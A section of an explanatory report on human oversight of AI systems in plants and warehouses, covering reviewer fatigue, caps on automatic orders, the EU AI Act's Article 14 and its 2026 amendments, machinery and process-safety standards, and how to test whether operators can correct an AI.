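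Rotating staff could help with both attention and skill. Anthropic's testers got worse as they reviewed more requests, so a planner might review orders for half an hour and then switch to other work. But even early in a session the testers caught only 17%, so fresh reviewers alone wouldn't solve the problem. Rotation may do more for skill, because a planner who spends one week in six on manual orders stays in practice and other people learn the job, although no one specialises as deeply.

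Caps on automatic release work even when nobody is paying attention. The dairy's 8,000 daily order lines are worth about €320,000 in total. If the software can't release more than €384,000 of orders in a day without a person, a fault can add at most €64,000 to a normal day's total before somebody has to check. This limits the harm from each missed error, which determines whether the 2.5 ratio is reached. A cap doesn't catch orders that are too small, and the person checking must still know what a sensible total is. Caps can also loosen over time, like other controls, if somebody raises one for the Christmas rush and forgets to lower it in January. Each increase should therefore have an end date, after which the software restores the old limit.

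## What law and safety standards require

Probably no law requires the dairy to cap its automatic orders, but it is legally required to have an emergency stop on its filling line. Lawmakers have mostly protected the corrections that prevent injuries or safeguard people's rights, and have let companies decide how to limit their own financial losses.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to understand their abilities and limits and monitor them for malfunctions. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with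 a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

Article 14 covers overrides and stops. It doesn't mention changing the system's goal, set a deadline for a correction to take effect, or require a fallback. Without a fallback, a company could comply by having an off switch that is too disruptive to use. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state may be the hardest to meet, since managers at the Torrance refinery mistakenly believed that their holding state was safe.

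The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the company that uses it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal newsletter In Principle, explains that the provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a night supervisor with a read-only login would lack the authority to intervene.

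*In Principle* notes that no article of the EU AI Act plainly orders deployers to keep a high-risk system under human oversight, and that the Act doesn't require providers to make a system that stops working when nobody is watching. It rejects the reading that a deployer has to choose suitable people only if it decides to have oversight, because the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures and the deployer must follow those instructions. That seems right, but a duty this important shouldn't have to be inferred. Article 26 is clearer that deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

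### Which of four systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product. The second applies if the system's use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act.

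The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, redefined a safety component. An AI system now counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only improves performance, saves effort or checks quality doesn't count, unless its failure would be dangerous.

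Suppose a camera system at the dairy stops a palletising robot when someone walks into its path. The camera system is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. If it also learns, EU machinery law requires an outside body to assess it, which makes it high-risk. Software that only packs the pots more tightly on the pallet is not high-risk, as long as a bad packing plan can't hurt anyone.

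Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk when they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) require such a system to directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, which excludes software that merely informs or optimises. For example, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk, but not a forecast of electricity demand.

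The examples aren't always consistent. An AI system that detects anomalies in a power grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. A system that warns of coming outages isn't high-risk either, partly because a false warning doesn't cause an outage. But that reason doesn't cover missed warnings, since operators who rely on the system may assume that all is well when it gives no warning. The drafts date from May, before the definition changed, so the final guidelines may classify such systems differently.

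A learned controller that runs a city's water pumps is harder to classify. It is probably high-risk if nothing else would prevent a burst main, but probably not if it exists to save electricity and a separate device limits the pressure. Annex III doesn't list chemical plants, so a language model supervising a reactor, as in Alhazmi's simulations, would be high-risk only through a product law, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment.

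A tool that allocates tasks to warehouse workers is high-risk if it bases its choices on their individual behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a logistics scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they decline shifts, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. Software that tracks parcels is not high-risk, and neither is an app that suggests busy areas to couriers who are free to ignore it. By this test, a tool that moves five people from packing to loading would probably not be high-risk if it picked any five, but it would be if it picked the five slowest packers.

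The stock-ordering agent probably falls outside both routes. It isn't a safety component, because a surplus of yoghurt wastes money without endangering anyone, and stock control isn't on the Annex III list. The size of the possible loss doesn't matter, so Article 14 wouldn't apply even to an agent that could bankrupt the dairy in a week, although it would apply to the shift scheduler. The dairy must still support its staff's understanding of the agent, as every company that uses AI must, but under explicit wording added to the Act in July, it needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding.

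| System | High-risk? | Oversight duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot | Yes, if an outside body must assess it | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| AI in a water or power network | Yes, if it protects the network or its failure would be dangerous | 2 December 2027 |
| Task allocation in a warehouse | Yes, if it uses workers' behaviour or traits | 2 December 2027 |
| Stock-ordering agent | Probably not | None |

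### The dates after the 2026 changes

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the July amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products. As of December 2026, no company has to provide the stop button that Article 14 describes.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. Under the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A warehouse scheduler first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without Article 14's protections. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding working products,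 but it gives providers a reason to put off redesigns that would make their systems easier to correct.

### Machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which is behaviour that can change through learning. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space. If the dairy's robot learns a shorter path to the pallet, the path still must not cross the walkway. The machine must also be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer has to keep this data for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard.

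The most relevant requirement is that people must be able to correct such a machine at all times to keep it inherently safe. This goes further than the stop button in Article 14, because switching a machine off doesn't correct it so that it can work safely again. The requirement covers only safety, and there is no legal right to a robot that stacks goods sensibly.

The Regulation requires a supervisory function for mobile machines that drive themselves, such as some warehouse vehicles. A supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine remotely or send it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while this function is inactive. *In Principle* found no such rule in the AI Act.

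The July amendments also made the Machinery Regulation the main law for AI in machines. Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to these machines. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. General workplace law will still require the dairy to train people and keep its machines safe, but it may not specify who must oversee the AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that no harmonised standards for AI exist under the Regulation yet. Until they do, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

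### Separate protection in process plants

Process plants were following stricter rules about separation long before the AI Act. IEC 61511, the main international standard for their automatic safety systems, such as interlocks, requires engineers to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that a fault there can't disable the protection. Operators must normally be able to trigger the final valves or breakers manually, without going through the safety system's computer. After a shutdown, the plant normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it, so a controller can't restart production by itself.

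The standard also limits how much credit a good controller can earn. Unless engineers have built the control system to safety standards, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Five years of perfect operation by an AI controller wouldn't change that. Suppose such a failure would burst a vessel if nothing intervened, and the owner will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The largest acceptable chance that the safety system fails when it is needed is

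$$\frac{1/5{,}000}{1/11} = 0.0022$$

or about one time in 450. This falls in safety integrity level 2, which covers systems that fail between one time in 100 and one in 1,000. If an AI supervisor upset the plant three times as often, the safety system could fail only about one time in 1,400, and the owner would need the more demanding level 3. A supervisor that intervenes needlessly can therefore make the protection around it more expensive.

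Regulators in several countries treat the standard IEC 61511 as good engineering practice, though it is not a law. Its approach suits AI well because engineers have to show that the protection works when the controller is wrong, and they can do this without understanding the controller. But the standard covers protection against explosions and leaks, so it doesn't help with an ordering agent or a tank that is slightly too cool.

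### Guidance and law outside the EU

In December 2025, CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand issued guidance on AI in industrial control. It sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether a plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. It also favours having the plant send data out to the AI without giving the AI permanent access back in. If the AI can't send commands to the plant, people don't have to override them. The guidance is voluntary, which limits its effect, but unlike Article 14 it is available now and applies to plants of every kind.

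The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 14. The process safety rule from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, covers plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals, including any dairy with at least 10,000 pounds of ammonia in its refrigeration system. These plants must have written procedures for emergency shutdown, make qualified operators responsible for it, and test alarms and interlocks. They must also review changes to their technology before making them, and giving an AI system control of setpoints would probably count as such a change. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that organisations have ways to override or deactivate a system that isn't performing as intended, but it is voluntary.

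China also relies on rules for particular activities. Its Work Safety Law forbids companies to switch off or damage alarms and protective equipment that directly affect safety, and lets workers stop work in an emergency that threatens them. Under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, services that schedule work must protect workers' pay and rest. The 2023 measures on generative AI don't apply to a company that uses a model internally without offering it to the public, so they wouldn't cover a factory's own planning agent.

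### Whether required oversight works

Manheim and Homewood object that the AI Act assumes human oversight is effective, a claim "asserted without evidence". The Act doesn't clearly define good oversight, so standards bodies have to define it. Manheim and Homewood also cite a legal scholar's warning that the person in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell". The EDPS adds that if lawmakers start from simple assumptions about oversight, companies may not know what they have to do. The evidence on automation bias and lost skill supports both concerns. A planner could have the training, authority and stop button that the Act requires and still approve nearly every wrong order.

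Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Manheim and Homewood point out that a second review can catch a reviewer's slips but not errors that neither reviewer understands. Two planners who have never seen a supplier fail may both approve an order that relies on it.

The Act arguably contains the means to fix this. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. A technical standard could extend this testing to the people overseeing the system, and require evidence that they correct enough faults in time. It could use the EDPS's definition, under which oversight is effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This is a persuasive argument about what the law could become, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the current law, because being able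 to require evidence doesn't show that oversight works.

A provider's test before sale might show that rested, newly trained operators can correct the system, but not that the night shift can still do so after two years with little to correct. The deployer would have to repeat the test on its own site with its own staff.

### Testing oversight in a plant

A plant could run the test on a simulator, with its usual crews and staffing, and mix faulty runs with normal ones.

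| Measure | What the testers record |
|---|---|
| Detection | The share of planted faults that the crew notices, including faults that set off no alarm |
| Time | How long the crew and the process take, compared with the time to the limit |
| Choice of action | The share of faults for which the crew's correction works |
| Restraint | How often the crew intervenes when nothing is wrong |
| Safe stop | Whether the plant reaches a safe state after the AI stops, and stays there |
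| Fallback | Output and errors during a shift without the AI |

The testers would also need to run the same faults with nobody intervening. Suppose the plant avoids harm in 57 of 60 faulty runs with a crew, and in 50 of 60 with only interlocks and control loops. The crew's net contribution is seven runs. A certificate that reported only the 95% success rate would overstate that contribution.

The number of runs matters too. If a crew really succeeds only 95% of the time, its chance of getting through $n$ independent runs without a failure is $0.95^n$. To show with 95% confidence that crews do better than that, the testers need

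$$0.95^n \le 0.05$$

which means 59 successful runs in a row. Six crews could manage this with ten runs each, and showing a success rate above 90% would take only 29. These are affordable numbers for a refinery, though perhaps not for a small dairy, which might test only its most dangerous equipment.

Crews who know that a fault is coming will pay more attention than usual, so the simulator results are probably a best case. The plant could check attention during ordinary work by inserting harmless errors. Managers could also see what to fix if each stage were recorded separately. If crews notice a fault quickly but can't bring the pressure down in time, more training in monitoring won't help, and the plant needs an automatic response or a slower process.
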